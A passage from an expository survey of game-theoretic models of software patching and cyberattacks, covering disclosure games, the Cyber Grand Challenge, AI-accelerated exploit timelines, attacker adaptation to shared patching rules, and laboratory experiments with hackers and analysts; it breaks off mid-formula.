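Suppose a vendor releases an update every month. The firm pays 6 for each installation and loses 3 for every month that a published update waits. Installing each update as it comes out costs 6 a month. Installing two at a time costs 4.5 a month, 3 for the work and 1.5 for the delay, so the firm installs every second month. If that delay also costs the vendor 4 a month in reputation and support calls, the firm and vendor together lose 8.5 a month, compared with 6 if the firm installed monthly.

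The vendor can fix this by paying 3.1 towards each installation. The firm then pays 2.9 a month if it installs every update and 2.95 if it installs every second one, so it installs them all. The vendor pays 3.1 instead of 4, and both are better off. The vendor could also make installation cheaper by releasing updates that don't need a restart.

### Solving a game backwards

In the games above, each side settles on a schedule. More often the right move depends on what has happened so far. That calls for a stochastic game like the one in the previous section, but with a state that both players can see. Lloyd Shapley showed in 1953 how to solve the zero-sum kind. If the game lasts a fixed number of rounds, the method starts with the last one and works back. The value of each state is the value of a one-round game in which every cell holds

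loss now + the average value of the next state.

Suppose the company has two flaws, A and B, with losses of 10 and 6 if exploited, and can do one job in each of two rounds. A successful attack leaves a backdoor, a hidden way back in, which the company's virus scanner removes half the time before the second round. Both sides see how the first round ended. In the second round, the company can either install the remaining patch or remove the backdoor. The saboteur can either attack the open flaw or use the backdoor, in which case the company loses another 6.

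The second round has three possible states:

- If there is no backdoor, the company installs the remaining patch and loses nothing.
- If there is a backdoor and A is open, the losses at stake are 10 and 6. This is the original two-flaw game, with a value of 3.75.
- If there is a backdoor and B is open, the losses at stake are 6 and 6, and the value is 3.

A successful first-round attack leads to a backdoor half the time, so half of that value goes into the first round's table.

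| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Patch A | 0 | 6 + 1.5 = 7.5 |
| Patch B | 10 + 1.875 = 11.875 | 0 |

The company now patches A with probability 11.875/19.375 = 0.61 and expects to lose 4.60 over the two rounds. If it had ignored the second round and kept to 0.625, its expected loss could have been as high as 4.69. Looking ahead makes little difference here because a backdoor makes both attacks worse by similar proportions. It matters more when an action changes what the other side knows.

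### Attack, stockpile or disclose

*How Shall We Play a Game?* (Bao, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2017) models two players, possibly governments, who run the same software and can attack each other's machines. In each round, a player who has found a new flaw chooses one of three actions.

| Action | Effect this round | What the other player may learn |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Damages the other player's machines | The exploit, if it detects the attack and copies it |
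| Stockpile | None | Nothing |
| Disclose and patch | Both players start installing the patch | The flaw, by comparing the old and new code |

Bao and colleagues call copying a detected attack a ricochet. Earlier models left it out, and most ended the game after one choice. Five quantities describe each player: its chance of finding the flaw in a round, its chance of detecting and copying an attack, how fast it installs a patch, how many rounds it needs to turn a patch into an exploit, and what it gains from an attack.

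Neither player knows whether the other has found the flaw. In general this makes a game almost impossible to solve, because each player has to form beliefs about the other's beliefs, and so on without end. Bao and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that both players know all ten quantities. Each can then calculate what the other must believe, and the beliefs become part of the public state. If *b* is the probability that a player already knows the flaw, *p* its chance of finding it and *q* its chance of copying an attack, its probability after a round in which the other player attacks is

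1 − (1 − *b*)(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

With *p* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.2, a player who starts with *b* = 0 has a 27% chance of knowing the flaw after three quiet rounds and a 63% chance after three rounds of attacks.

Disclosure simplifies the game. The player who disclosed the flaw already knows it, so the other player reveals nothing by attacking and should attack as soon as it has an exploit, until the patch is installed everywhere. Only the discloser still has a choice to make. Before disclosure, the program works backwards from the last round, as in the two-round example. This took less than ten seconds for games of up to 50 rounds.

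In each round, however, the calculation considers only pure strategies, and finds the one that does best for a player when the other replies to it. In the two-flaw game, the company would patch A every time under this method. When a state has no equilibrium in pure strategies, the result is only what the player can guarantee without randomising. The formulas also contain two errors that need correcting before reuse. The formula for expected payoffs swaps the probability that a player knows the flaw with the probability that it doesn't, and the payoff table uses the share of machines patched instead of the share still unpatched.

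### When neither side attacks

Bao and colleagues give a counterexample to the conclusion, drawn by Moore, Friedman and Procaccia from an earlier model, that at least one player will always attack. Player 1 finds flaws easily and gains 2 from each round of attack. Player 2 rarely finds them but copies 90% of the attacks it receives, and would gain 20 from each round of attack. Player 1 discloses the flaw, and both sides finish patching before player 2 can build an exploit from the patch. If player 1 attacked, it would probably give player 2 the exploit, and if it stockpiled the flaw, player 2 might find it independently.

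This peace depends on both copying and fast patching. When Bao and colleagues set the chance of copying to zero, both players attacked until the end. When player 2 needed 20 rounds to patch instead of 10, player 1 attacked. In another example, the best plan for a player who patches quickly is to disclose the flaw and attack two rounds later, while the other side is still installing the patch. So a government that discloses a flaw may still plan to exploit it.

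For a company that only defends, the useful part of the model begins when the patch is released. Attackers are then sure to learn of the flaw, and the outcome depends only on whether the company finishes installing the patch before they have an exploit.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge test

The Cyber Grand Challenge was a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which programs found flaws, wrote exploits and patched their own copies of the software without human help. The final, in 2016, had 95 rounds. The team Shellphish, which came third, attacked and patched as soon as it could, so its record is a fair guide to what its tools could do. Bao and colleagues replayed the contest with a version of Shellphish that followed their model, treating all the other teams as a single opponent.

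| | Shellphish's actual score | Score with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Last rounds (from round 80), 11 programs | 38,599 | 40,733 |
| Whole final | 254,452 | 268,543 |

With quantities estimated from the first 80 rounds, the model improved the score in the late rounds on five of the 11 programs and left the others unchanged. For the whole final, Bao and colleagues estimated the quantities from the first 15 rounds. The new score would have moved Shellphish from third place to second, which paid $250,000 more, and put it about 6,500 points ahead of the actual runner-up and 1,500 behind the winner.

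Both gains are about 5.5%, but they are weak evidence of the value of anticipating an opponent. The other teams' moves stayed the same, as in the replays of old attacks that Jiang and colleagues criticise. Because the contest was not zero-sum, Bao and colleagues also calculated the equilibrium one round at a time, without the planning over many rounds that distinguishes their model. Patches could lose points by reducing a program's availability, and part of the improvement came from the new version measuring this loss and withdrawing some patches after one round.

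### Learning to choose a patching rule

*CyGATE*, the partly observed game from the previous section, is the first version, from August 2025, of the paper in which Jiang and colleagues now study replay. Its intruder must guess which flaws are unpatched, and each failed exploit makes it more confident that the flaw is patched. Suppose the intruder starts with a 50% estimate that a flaw is patched, and its exploit fails 90% of the time on a patched machine and 40% on an unpatched one. After one failure, the probability of a patch rises to 69%, and a different target may now look better.

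Jiang and colleagues compared five patching rules on a simulated network of office machines, a public web server and industrial controllers. The intruder's methods follow those of APT3, a known hacking group. They tested each rule over 100 runs, with a patching budget of $7,500. Four of the rules are fixed, while CyGATE's uses Q-learning, a method that learns from repeated trials which action works best in each situation. Its actions are preset ways of weighting severity, likelihood of exploitation, the value of the machine and the cost of the patch.

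| Rule | Value protected | Spent on patches | Protected minus spent | Runs with no break-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score | $168,870 | $3,722 | $165,148 | 7% |
| CVSS and EPSS | $166,640 | $6,815 | $159,825 | 6% |
| Value of the machine | $172,390 | $3,885 | $168,505 | 11% |
| Risk removed per dollar | $171,340 | $5,671 | $165,669 | 7% |
| CyGATE | $175,510 | $7,266 | $168,244 | 21% |

CyGATE protected the most value and spent the most. The paper defines the defender's net result as the value protected minus the cost of patching, and by that measure the rule that protects the most valuable machines beat CyGATE by $261. CyGATE's clearest advantage was the share of runs with no break-in, 21% against 11%, but with 100 runs per rule, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in twenty. Intruders' attempts to move between machines succeeded 18% of the time under CyGATE and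 25% under the CVSS rule.

Jiang and colleagues set up a game but don't report an equilibrium. The defender learned its rule by practising in the simulated APT3 campaign, and an attacker who studied that rule might find a way around it.

### The Oracle's Gambit

In these models, each side works at a fixed speed. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) makes that speed depend on which AI model each side can use. An AI laboratory with a new model that is good at finding and exploiting flaws decides whether to release it to everyone at once, give defenders a head start, or withhold it from both sides. The defender and attacker then play a 48-week stochastic game.

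In Landolt and colleagues' game, the defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch. Customers install it at a steady rate, so that all machines are patched after nine weeks, based on the software industry's average repair time of 63 days. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, and can also reverse-engineer the patch once it is out. Each side attempts one step a week, and its chance of success depends on that side's AI model. Landolt and colleagues solve the game by backward induction and, unlike Bao and colleagues, allow mixed strategies.

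A step that succeeds with probability κ each week takes 1/κ weeks on average. Adding up the steps with the paper's estimated probabilities, and allowing one week for shipping, gives these times when both sides use the same model:

| Model used by both sides | Weeks until exploit is ready | Weeks until patch ships |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3 | 34.7 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 22.6 | 21.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14.2 | 15.0 |
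| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 |

Better models speed up both sides, but the attacker gains more because it has fewer steps and the latest model in the table improved most at writing exploits. Installation still takes nine weeks. In the solved game with two flaws, the defender's loss falls only slightly, from 13.8 with GPT-4o to 13.2 with Mythos Preview, where 1 is a week of attacks on a completely unpatched flaw. The frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34. Landolt and colleagues call this a Red Queen's race, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

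If the defender has Mythos Preview while the attacker still has Opus 4.6, the patch ships after 10.2 weeks on average and the exploit takes 11.7, so the defender is ahead again. The defender's loss falls to 9.5 and the frequency of attacks to 0.26. Withholding the model from everyone doesn't have this effect, because both sides stay at the older level. Under Landolt and colleagues' assumed costs, the laboratory's best choice is to give defenders 24 weeks of exclusive access.

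### How Landolt and colleagues estimated the rates

The weekly probabilities are estimates, since nobody has measured them. Landolt and colleagues obtained them from a panel of five simulated experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer, all played by OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Each expert used published test results on hacking and programming, along with documentation for the model being assessed, to estimate the chance that each step would succeed in a week. For Mythos Preview, the panel's average estimate for writing an exploit was 0.26 ± 0.08.

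When Landolt and colleagues drew the probabilities at random from these ranges, a head start was the best choice in 80% to 95% of cases, depending on the pair of models. But five characters played by one language model share that model's errors, so the true range is probably wider. The length of the head start is even less certain. It is 24 weeks with two flaws and 12 with one, and depends on a cost of delay that Landolt and colleagues chose from a range where the laboratory's decision isn't obvious.

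Landolt and colleagues' conclusion that a head start helps is more robust, since it requires only that the defender be faster than the attacker for a while. It assumes that attackers cannot get an equally good model elsewhere, and the paper leaves competition between laboratories to later work. Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview, and Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before the public release. This shows that defenders can use a head start, but not how many attacks it prevented.

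Of the five probabilities, those for testing and writing patches had the most effect on the defender's loss, and the one for working backwards from a patch had the least. Installation speed also matters, and a company can change it without help from an AI laboratory. Working backwards from a patch is a serious option for the attacker when customers take nine weeks to install it, but that option almost disappears when they install it within about two weeks.

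## How attackers adapt when many organisations follow the same patching rule

An attacker who targets thousands of organisations can ignore the patching habits of any one of them, but not a rule that most of them share. BOD 26-04 affects more than federal agencies because FedRAMP requires the cloud services it approves to adopt matching rules, and CISA recommends the approach to any organisation. Jiang and colleagues built their leader-follower game to find out when the attacker's reaction to a shared rule changes which rule is best.

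### A game with a public catalogue

The game has eight vulnerabilities and lasts eight periods. Each vulnerability becomes public in one of the first four periods and affects 20 to 100 machines. In every period, an attack causes the defenders a fixed loss for each machine that is still vulnerable. The loss is four times as large if the vulnerability is reachable from the internet, and twice as large if attackers can automate the exploit.

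In each period, the defenders routinely repair 5% of the machines still open to each published flaw. They also have a patching budget big enough to repair another 5% of the original total. The rules differ only in how the defenders spend this budget.

The attacker sees the rule, chooses which exploits to build, pays for each one and gains whatever the defenders lose. In the main tests, an exploit is ready as soon as the flaw is public. Defenders notice the attacks one period later, and the flaw enters a public catalogue one period after that if it has a remedy. Defenders whose rule relies on the catalogue therefore start two periods behind the attacker.

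The defenders also see a publication score for each flaw, which estimates the damage per open machine. In the main tests, the score correctly ranks two flaws with different damage 70% of the time.

| Rule | How the defenders spend the budget |
|---|---|
| Status quo | 80% on listed flaws in proportion to their open machines, the rest by publication score |
| Listed-first | All of it on listed flaws in proportion to their open machines, then anything left over by publication score |
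| Score-first | By publication score, ignoring the catalogue |
| Listed-then-score | Listed flaws in order of score, then the others in order of score |
| Probability-only | By predicted probability of exploitation |
| Probability times score | By the product of the two |

With eight flaws, the attacker has 256 possible sets of exploits. The game uses a logit response, so the attacker chooses more profitable sets more often but not always. When one set earns more than another by the amount an average flaw would yield if nobody ever patched it, the attacker is about 55 times as likely to choose the more profitable set.

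Jiang and colleagues evaluate each rule in two ways. In replay, they work out how the attacker responds to the status quo, then calculate what the defenders would lose to those same attacks under the new rule. In the other, the attacker responds to the new rule.

### A two-flaw example

A smaller example from the paper has two flaws and an attacker who always picks the most profitable set of flaws. Flaw U is on 40 machines and does 2 points of damage per machine in each period. It has no official remedy, so it never enters the catalogue. Oddly, the model still lets defenders repair it, but the example only needs a flaw that stays out of the catalogue. Flaw L is on 100 machines, does 1 point of damage on each, and enters the catalogue in the third period if the attacker uses it. Besides the routine repairs, the defenders can repair seven machines per period.

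Under score-first, the defenders use those seven repairs on U until it is gone, because U does more damage per machine. Under listed-first, they do the same for two periods and then switch to L. The table shows the total loss over eight periods, which equals the attacker's gain before costs.

| Flaws attacked | Status quo | Listed-first | Score-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| U only | 228.8 | 228.8 | 228.8 |
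| L only | 594.6 | 574.9 | 650.5 |
| Both | 935.1 | 954.8 | 879.2 |

An attacker who already has an exploit for L can gain another 229 points from U under score-first, 341 under the status quo and 380 under listed-first. Suppose each exploit costs 360 points to build. Under the status quo, the attacker builds only the exploit for L. An analyst who replays those attacks finds that the defenders would lose 575 under listed-first and 650 under score-first, and recommends listed-first. But once the defenders adopt listed-first, they neglect U, and the 380 points available from U exceed the cost of an exploit. The attacker then uses both flaws, and the defenders lose 955. Under score-first, the attacker would still use only L, and the defenders would lose 650.

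The result depends on the cost of an exploit.

| Cost of each exploit | Attacked under the status quo | Attacked under listed-first | Attacked under score-first | Better rule in replay | Better rule after adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 229 | Both | Both | Both | Score-first by 76 | Score-first by 76 |
| 229 to 341 | Both | Both | L | Score-first by 76 | Score-first by 304 |
| 341 to 380 | L | Both | L | Listed-first by 76 | Score-first by 304 |
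| 380 to 575 | L | L | L | Listed-first by 76 | Listed-first by 76 |
| 575 to 595 | L | Neither | L | Listed-first by 76 | Listed-first by 650 |
| 595 to 650 | Neither | Neither | L | Equal | Listed-first by 650 |
| Over 650 | Neither | Neither | Neither | Equal | Equal |

Replay leads to the wrong choice of rule only when an exploit costs between 341 and 380, but it also gives the wrong size for the gap between the rules in three other rows. When the cost is between 595 and 650, nobody attacks under the status quo, so there are no attacks to replay and the two rules look equally good. If the defenders then chose score-first, they would patch L so slowly that it became worth attacking, and they would lose 650.

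### The main tests

For their main comparison, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,600 random sets of eight flaws. They fixed the costs, the comparisons and the pass marks before running the tests. A difference between two rules counted only if its 95% confidence interval excluded zero and it was at least 2% of the status-quo loss. That loss is what the defenders lose if they all keep the status quo and the attacker responds to it.

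The table gives the cost of an exploit of average difficulty as a fraction of what an average flaw would yield if nobody patched it. All defenders adopt the rule.

| Cost of an exploit | Lower loss in replay | Lower loss after adoption |
|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | Score-first, by 36.7 points | Score-first, by 82.8 points |
| 0.71 | Listed-first, by 23.3 points | Score-first, by 36.0 points |
| 1.19 | Listed-first, by 47.2 points | Listed-first, by 82.1 points |

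At the middle cost, listed-first does better than score-first by 3.0% of the status-quo loss in replay, but worse by 4.7% after adoption. All three results met the pass marks.

Most of the change in loss comes from the number of exploits the attacker builds, which averages 3.68 out of eight under listed-first and 3.19 under score-first. Compared with replay, the attacker builds fewer exploits under score-first, which reduces the defenders' loss by 88 points. But it still builds the more damaging ones, which adds back 46 points. Under listed-first, the attacker builds more exploits than under the status quo, and the total loss rises by 17 points.

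The reversal occurred at just three of the 21 costs that Jiang and colleagues tried, where the two rules had similar losses. When the attacker could finish only one exploit per period, the reversal disappeared and listed-first did better in both evaluations.

The accuracy of the publication score can matter as much as the exploit cost. In a separate test with 400 sets of flaws, score-first beat listed-first by 21.3% of the status-quo loss when the score was exact and an exploit cost 0.84. When the score ranked pairs correctly only 55% of the time, barely better than chance, listed-first beat score-first by 13.2%. Both figures account for the attacker's response.

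Listed-first may also be a needlessly weak way to use a catalogue, because it spreads repairs across all the listed flaws regardless of the damage they do. Listed-then-score repairs the most damaging listed flaws first, and had a clearly lower loss than listed-first in 201 of 252 combinations of cost, score quality and attacker capacity. Listed-first was clearly better in only two. A team that works from the KEV catalogue can make this change at no cost. But replay can mislead an analyst about listed-then-score too, because at three costs the rule clearly beat score-first in replay and clearly lost to it after adoption.

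### How many organisations have to switch

Jiang and colleagues also varied the share of organisations that the attacker believes have adopted the new rule, although all of them have. The result is the same as in replay if the attacker believes that none have switched, and the same as after adoption if the attacker believes that all have. At the middle cost, score-first overtakes listed-first when the attacker believes that about 43% have switched (95% interval 32% to 54%).

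The two-flaw example shows why there is a crossing point. When an exploit costs 360 points, an attacker who believes that nobody has adopted listed-first expects U to add only 341, so U isn't worth attacking. Each 10% of organisations on listed-first adds almost 4 points to that estimate, so U becomes worth attacking once the attacker thinks about half have switched. The 43% depends on invented costs, so it is not a forecast of how many organisations can follow BOD 26-04 before attackers react.

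A single small organisation barely affects an attacker's expected earnings, so it faces nearly the same attacks whichever patching rule it picks. Jiang and colleagues prove that as the share of adopters shrinks towards zero, the adopters' own loss approaches the loss estimated by replaying past exploitation. A company of ordinary size can therefore use records of past exploitation to choose a rule, if the records are good and other organisations don't all change their rules at the same time.

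That proviso matters because the same evidence is available to everyone. In the two-flaw example with exploits at 360, the first company to switch from the status quo to listed-first cuts its loss from 595 to 575 (scaled to its size). Others have the same reason to switch. When about half have done so, the attacker adds U, and the average loss rises from 585 to 945. Each company made a sensible choice given the attacks it faced, but all end up worse off, including those that never switched.

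When only a few organisations adopt the rule, the attacker's plans change only a little, but that change affects every organisation, so the total effect on organisations that don't adopt it can be as large as the benefit to those that do. Replay is therefore not enough to evaluate a government directive or a vendor's default setting, even one that few organisations follow at first.

In the simulations, ignoring the attacker's response added little loss at moderate adoption. When 30% of organisations adopted a new rule, the rankings of listed-first and score-first still reversed at the middle cost, but at least one of the gaps between them was below 2%. In another test at 30% adoption, one analyst used replay to divide the budget between listed flaws and the score queue, and another predicted the attacker's response. The second analyst's loss was lower by only 0.72% of the status-quo loss,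 less than the pass mark required.

### Ranking by predicted exploitation

A team can also rank flaws by a predicted probability of exploitation, such as EPSS. Jiang and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to simulated exploitation under the status quo, using information available at publication, such as the number of exposed machines and the score. They then froze the model and let the defenders rank flaws by its output.

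At a cost of 0.84, probability-only lost less than score-first in replay, by 2.6% of the status-quo loss. After adoption it lost more, by 11.9% of the status-quo loss. The predictions also became less accurate. The predictor put two flaws in the right order of exploitation 65.3% of the time when defenders used score-first, but 56.8% of the time when they used the predictor itself, because the attacker moved to flaws that it had marked as unlikely targets.

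The two evaluations disagreed on probability-only at 12 of the 21 costs, compared with three for listed-first. This is partly because ranking by likelihood ignores how much damage each flaw does. When the defenders multiplied the probability by the publication score, they lost 1.1% less after adoption than under score-first. The gain was small, but there was a gain in both evaluations.

Lower accuracy does not always mean a worse rule. Jiang and colleagues also tried an ideal predictor that knew the exact exploitation probabilities under the status quo. Its accuracy fell by 17 percentage points when the defenders used it, twice as much as for the fitted predictor, yet the defenders lost 139 points less than under score-first. Forecast accuracy alone is therefore not enough to decide whether defenders should rank by a predictor.

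Refitting the predictor after attackers had changed their behaviour made the results swing back and forth over ten rounds at the same cost. Probability-only lost 70 to 84 points more than score-first in even-numbered rounds, while the two rules were about level in odd-numbered rounds.

This is probably because the predictor's weights swing back and forth. In one round, it gives most weight to how many machines have the flaw, so the defenders leave flaws with high scores open for longer. The attacker moves to those, and the next refit gives more weight to the score. The defenders then patch high-scoring flaws first, the attacker goes back to widespread ones, and the following refit shifts weight back to the number of machines affected. This is the same cycle of best responses as in the tram game, with one refit per turn.

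Two kinds of smoothing stopped most of the swinging. A pooled refit uses data from every round so far, and a damped refit averages the new data with the previous targets. The table shows the points saved in the tenth round compared with score-first, after the attacker's response.

| Method | Cost 0.21 | Cost 0.84 | Cost 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability-only, refitted on the latest round | −56.4 | −79.8 | −45.9 |
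| Probability-only, pooled | −44.6 | −14.8 | +18.7 |
| Probability-only, damped | −44.2 | −13.7 | +18.9 |
| Probability times score, refitted on the latest round | +0.3 | +8.6 | +19.0 |

At the middle cost, the pooled version still looked 36 points better than score-first in replay, but it was actually 15 points worse. Smoothing makes a predictor stable but does not correct this error. Multiplying by the score did at least as well as score-first at all three costs, although the gain at the lowest cost is indistinguishable from zero.

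Jiang and colleagues did not test EPSS, which uses different data and a different method from this predictor. The next section covers how well EPSS predicts real exploitation.

### How far the simulations apply

The exploit costs and the quality of the scores are invented, so nobody can say which column of the table above applies to a real security team. The model also assumes that the attacker knows the rule, the share of organisations that follow it and everything about the flaws, and gains exactly what the defenders lose. Real attackers may learn of a new rule late or never, and some would hold back to avoid discovery.

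In one variant, Jiang and colleagues used public records of 244,134 vulnerabilities published since April 2021 to set the share that attackers can reach over a network (74%) and the share with automatable exploits (23%). The rankings still reversed at some exploit costs, but only where the attacker built exploits for 38% to 70% of the flaws. When exploits cost 2.0 and the attacker built them for only about 4% of flaws, listed-first beat score-first by 28 points in replay and by 138 after adoption. At the same cost, probability-only seemed to save 42 points in replay, but its true effect was too close to zero to tell whether it helped or hurt.

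Sparse attacks look more like the real world, where the KEV catalogue contains 0.41% of those vulnerabilities. That figure covers flaws across all software, so it is not directly comparable with the percentage of exploits in a small simulated backlog. Still, the sparse cases suggest that replay may be wrong about the size of an improvement more often than about which rule is better.

The results seem to hold with more than eight flaws. With 32 flaws and a cost of 0.84, listed-first did 6.0% better in replay, and score-first did 8.6% better after adoption. This test used only 60 random sets and approximated the attacker's response.

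One of the paper's theorems limits how far replay can overstate the loss after adoption. If the attacker always picks the most profitable set, the overstatement is at most what the attacker saves on building exploits. In the two-flaw example with exploits at 300, score-first loses 879 in replay and 650 after adoption. The difference of 229 is less than the 300 the attacker saves by not building an exploit for U. If exploits cost nothing, the attacker has nothing to save, so the real loss is at least as high as the replay figure. As exploits become cheaper, a rule's past record is therefore more likely to make it look safer than it is.

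No experiment has yet measured how attackers respond to a widely adopted patching rule. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* gives some reason to expect a slow response. It predicts long gaps between mass attackers' new exploits, and a study it cites found that patches can take more than six months to reach 90% of vulnerable machines. If that pace still holds, testing a new rule on past attack data may accurately predict how well it works in the first months but not later, when its adopters have stopped checking whether it still works.

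### Attacks that move to someone else

In the simulations, attackers respond to a rule by switching to other flaws, but they can also switch victims. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) considers an attacker who chooses, from many organisations, the one with the highest expected value, which is the value of a successful attack times its chance of success. The target may not be the weakest organisation, since a fairly well-defended bank may be worth more to attack than a poorly defended bakery. Any defender that improves its security pushes the attacker towards another.

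Suppose an attacker will attack the easier of two similar companies, choosing at random if they are equally easy. An attack has a 50% chance of success, or 40% if the company spends 2 on faster patching. A successful attack costs the victim 10.

| | Other company spends | Other company does not |
|---|---|---|
| Company spends | Costs it 4 | Costs it 2 |
| Company does not spend | Costs it 5 | Costs it 2.5 |

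Each company does better by spending, whatever the other does, so both spend and each bears a cost of 4, compared with 2.5 if neither had spent. Most of the benefit to a company comes from diverting the attacker to the other company. If the attacker attacked both companies regardless, spending 2 would save each of them only 1, so neither would spend.

Bono argues that companies therefore spend too much on private defence, but reaches this conclusion by extending a formal model of a single defender, without solving a game with many. Bono draws on *Network Security and Contagion*, in which Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar (2013) modelled many connected defenders. They found conditions under which defenders invest too little, and showed that an attacker who chooses where to strike gives each defender an extra incentive to invest too much, because investing moves the attack elsewhere in the network.

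*Cyber Risk in General Equilibrium* (Baksy and Caratelli, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about policy. In its model of a whole economy, attackers also favour attractive firms, but they pay for every attack, and successful attacks make other firms less productive, so better security at one firm benefits others. The subsidy that maximises output would raise firms' investment in security by almost 11%.

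The disagreement depends largely on what a deterred attacker does next. If the attacker always finds another victim, private defence mostly moves the harm around. If some attackers give up because too few targets are worth attacking, everyone gains from each firm's defence, and firms will do too little of it. Neither paper measures which happens more often. The two-flaw games earlier suggest that the cost of an exploit also matters, since an attacker with low-cost exploits has little reason to stop.

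Baksy and Caratelli predict that displaced attacks will hit medium-sized firms hardest, because small firms are not worth attacking and the largest defend themselves well. In a public database of US incidents, the share at firms with 101 to 1,000 employees rose from about 16% in 2010 to nearly 36% in 2022. The rise fits the prediction but could also reflect changes in who reports, because the database relies on voluntary contributions.

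### Shared warnings

Bono expects organisations to invest too little in sharing information about attacks, since each contributor bears the cost and receives only part of the benefit. His formal model shows the value of connecting information within one company, which spreads a fixed capacity for examining alerts over ten systems. If the company examines each system separately, the attacker's advantage per unit of effort, relative to the defender's, is ten times what it would be with a single system. If it uses every alert to protect all ten systems, the attacker's relative advantage is the same as with one. Bono argues by analogy that many organisations sharing information would catch attack campaigns that none of them could see alone.

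The KEV catalogue is a public version of such sharing, since it uses evidence from one victim to warn everyone. The warning often comes quickly. Among the listed vulnerabilities in Jiang and colleagues' public records, the median lag before listing was 15 days, though for a quarter of them it was at least 117 days.

But in the simulations, faster warnings did not always help, because their value depended on what defenders would have done without them. Jiang and colleagues delayed every listing by two more periods while the defenders kept to the status quo. The delay raised the loss by 49 points when the publication score was right 55% of the time, but lowered it by 28 points when the score was exact. Under the status quo, defenders respond to each new listing by taking repairs away from the score queue and spreading them evenly over the listed flaws, which is a mistake if the queue was already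 in the right order.

### Hackers who follow the users

Displacement may also reverse if customers notice which organisations are safer. Arce's *Cybersecurity and Market Share in Digital Ecosystems with Network Externalities* models two competing platforms, such as Microsoft Office and Google Docs, whose users benefit when others use the same platform. Each platform decides how intensively to monitor for attacks, users choose a platform, and hackers choose which one to attack. A breach deprives users of the platform's benefit.

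More monitoring makes a platform less attractive to hackers, but it also brings in users, which makes the platform more attractive to attack. Suppose a breach earns hackers 10, getting caught costs them 10, and each attack costs 1. If two platforms each catch 30% of attacks, an attack earns 3 on average, which the model multiplies by the platform's share of users. If one platform raises its rate to 35%, its figure falls from 3 to 2. With users evenly split, an attack on that platform is now worth 1, compared with 1.5 for its rival, so hackers move to the rival. But if the safer platform's share of users passes 60%, it becomes the better target again.

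Arce derives the direction of each of these incentives but not their relative strength, so the model does not determine whether better defence attracts or repels attacks overall. The many studies Arce cites, in which larger or better-known targets suffer more attacks, support the link from size to attacks but do not show that improved security caused the growth. Reporting rules also tend to be stricter for large firms, which may make them look like more frequent targets than they are.

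The paper also concludes that rival platforms' defences rise together, but its derivation shows only how much more one platform must monitor to keep its share of users when the other monitors more. It does not show that the extra monitoring is worth its cost. A rival with a small share might do better to let the safer platform have both the users and the hackers.

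## How the models have been tested

Most results so far come from calculations or from simulated attackers whose behaviour the researchers chose. Researchers have also tested whether people behave as a Nash equilibrium predicts, by asking volunteers to play hackers and security analysts against each other.

### Hackers and analysts in the laboratory

Maqbool, Aggarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Cyber Security*, paired students at the Indian Institute of Technology Mandi for 50 rounds of a game. In each round the hacker chose whether to attack and the analyst chose whether to defend, and both then saw what the other had done. The hacker gained 5 points for an undetected attack and lost 10 for a caught one. The analyst gained 5 points for catching an attack, lost 5 for missing one, and lost 5 for a false alarm, which meant defending when no attack came. Two other groups played the same game,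 except that analysts in one group lost 50 points for a false alarm and analysts in the other lost 50 for a miss. Each version had 25 pairs.

In equilibrium, the larger penalties should change only the hackers' behaviour. The hacker is indifferent when 5(1 − *q*) = 10*q*, where *q* is how often the analyst defends, so the analyst should defend a third of the time whatever the penalties are. If a false alarm costs *F* and a miss costs *M*, the analyst is indifferent when the hacker attacks with probability *F*/(5 + *F* + *M*).

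| Analyst's penalties | Attack rate in equilibrium | Actual attack rate | Defend rate in equilibrium | Actual defend rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 for either mistake | 33% | 33% | 33% | 46% |
| 50 for a false alarm | 83% | 45% | 33% | 31% |
| 50 for a miss | 8% | 24% | 33% | 62% |

The analysts reacted strongly to penalties that, according to the model, should not have changed their behaviour. They defended less when the penalty for false alarms was high and more when the penalty for misses was high. The hackers' behaviour changed in the predicted direction, but by only about a quarter of the predicted amount in one group and a third in the other.

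Two of the six rates match the equilibrium, including the analysts' rate in the false-alarm group, but matching it did not help those analysts. The hackers they faced attacked 45% of the time, far below the equilibrium rate of 83%, so an analyst's best response was never to defend, and doing so would have lost 2.25 points a round. If the two players' choices were independent, the analysts lost about 9.4 points a round by defending 31% of the time, more than twice the 4.2 they would have lost if both sides had played the equilibrium. Maqbool and colleagues suggest that organisations may do better to penalise false alarms than misses, partly because this kept analysts at their equilibrium rate. But that rate has no special value against an opponent who is not playing the equilibrium.

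Players had little money at stake. They received 50 cents plus a bonus of at most 11 cents. Every 250 points were worth 1.5 cents, so a 50-point penalty cost a player 0.3 cents. The students also knew the whole payoff table, unlike real analysts and attackers.

In an earlier experiment, which Maqbool and colleagues use to check their results, people played against computer opponents that kept to the equilibrium rates. Analysts defended 64% of the time when the computer attacked 33% of the time. Although this looks like a bigger mistake than the 46% in the table, it did not lower the analysts' average payoff, because all their choices are equally good against an opponent who plays the equilibrium. Experiments in which both players are human are a better test of whether people's mistakes matter.

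In the 2020 game, a defence lasts only one round, so it resembles checking an alarm more than installing a patch. Maqbool, Pammi and Dutt (2019), in *Behavioral Cybersecurity*, used cognitive models and Markov games, also called stochastic games, to study patching itself.

### A model of what players remember

Maqbool and colleagues used instance-based learning theory, a model of how people decide from experience, to explain why the players deviated from the equilibrium. In the model, a player remembers each action with its outcome. To choose again, the player averages the remembered outcomes of each action, giving more weight to those that come to mind easily, and picks the action with the higher average.

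How easily an outcome comes to mind depends on how often and how recently it occurred. Its strength in round *t* is

ln(Σ (*t* − *t*ᵢ)^(−*d*)) + noise,

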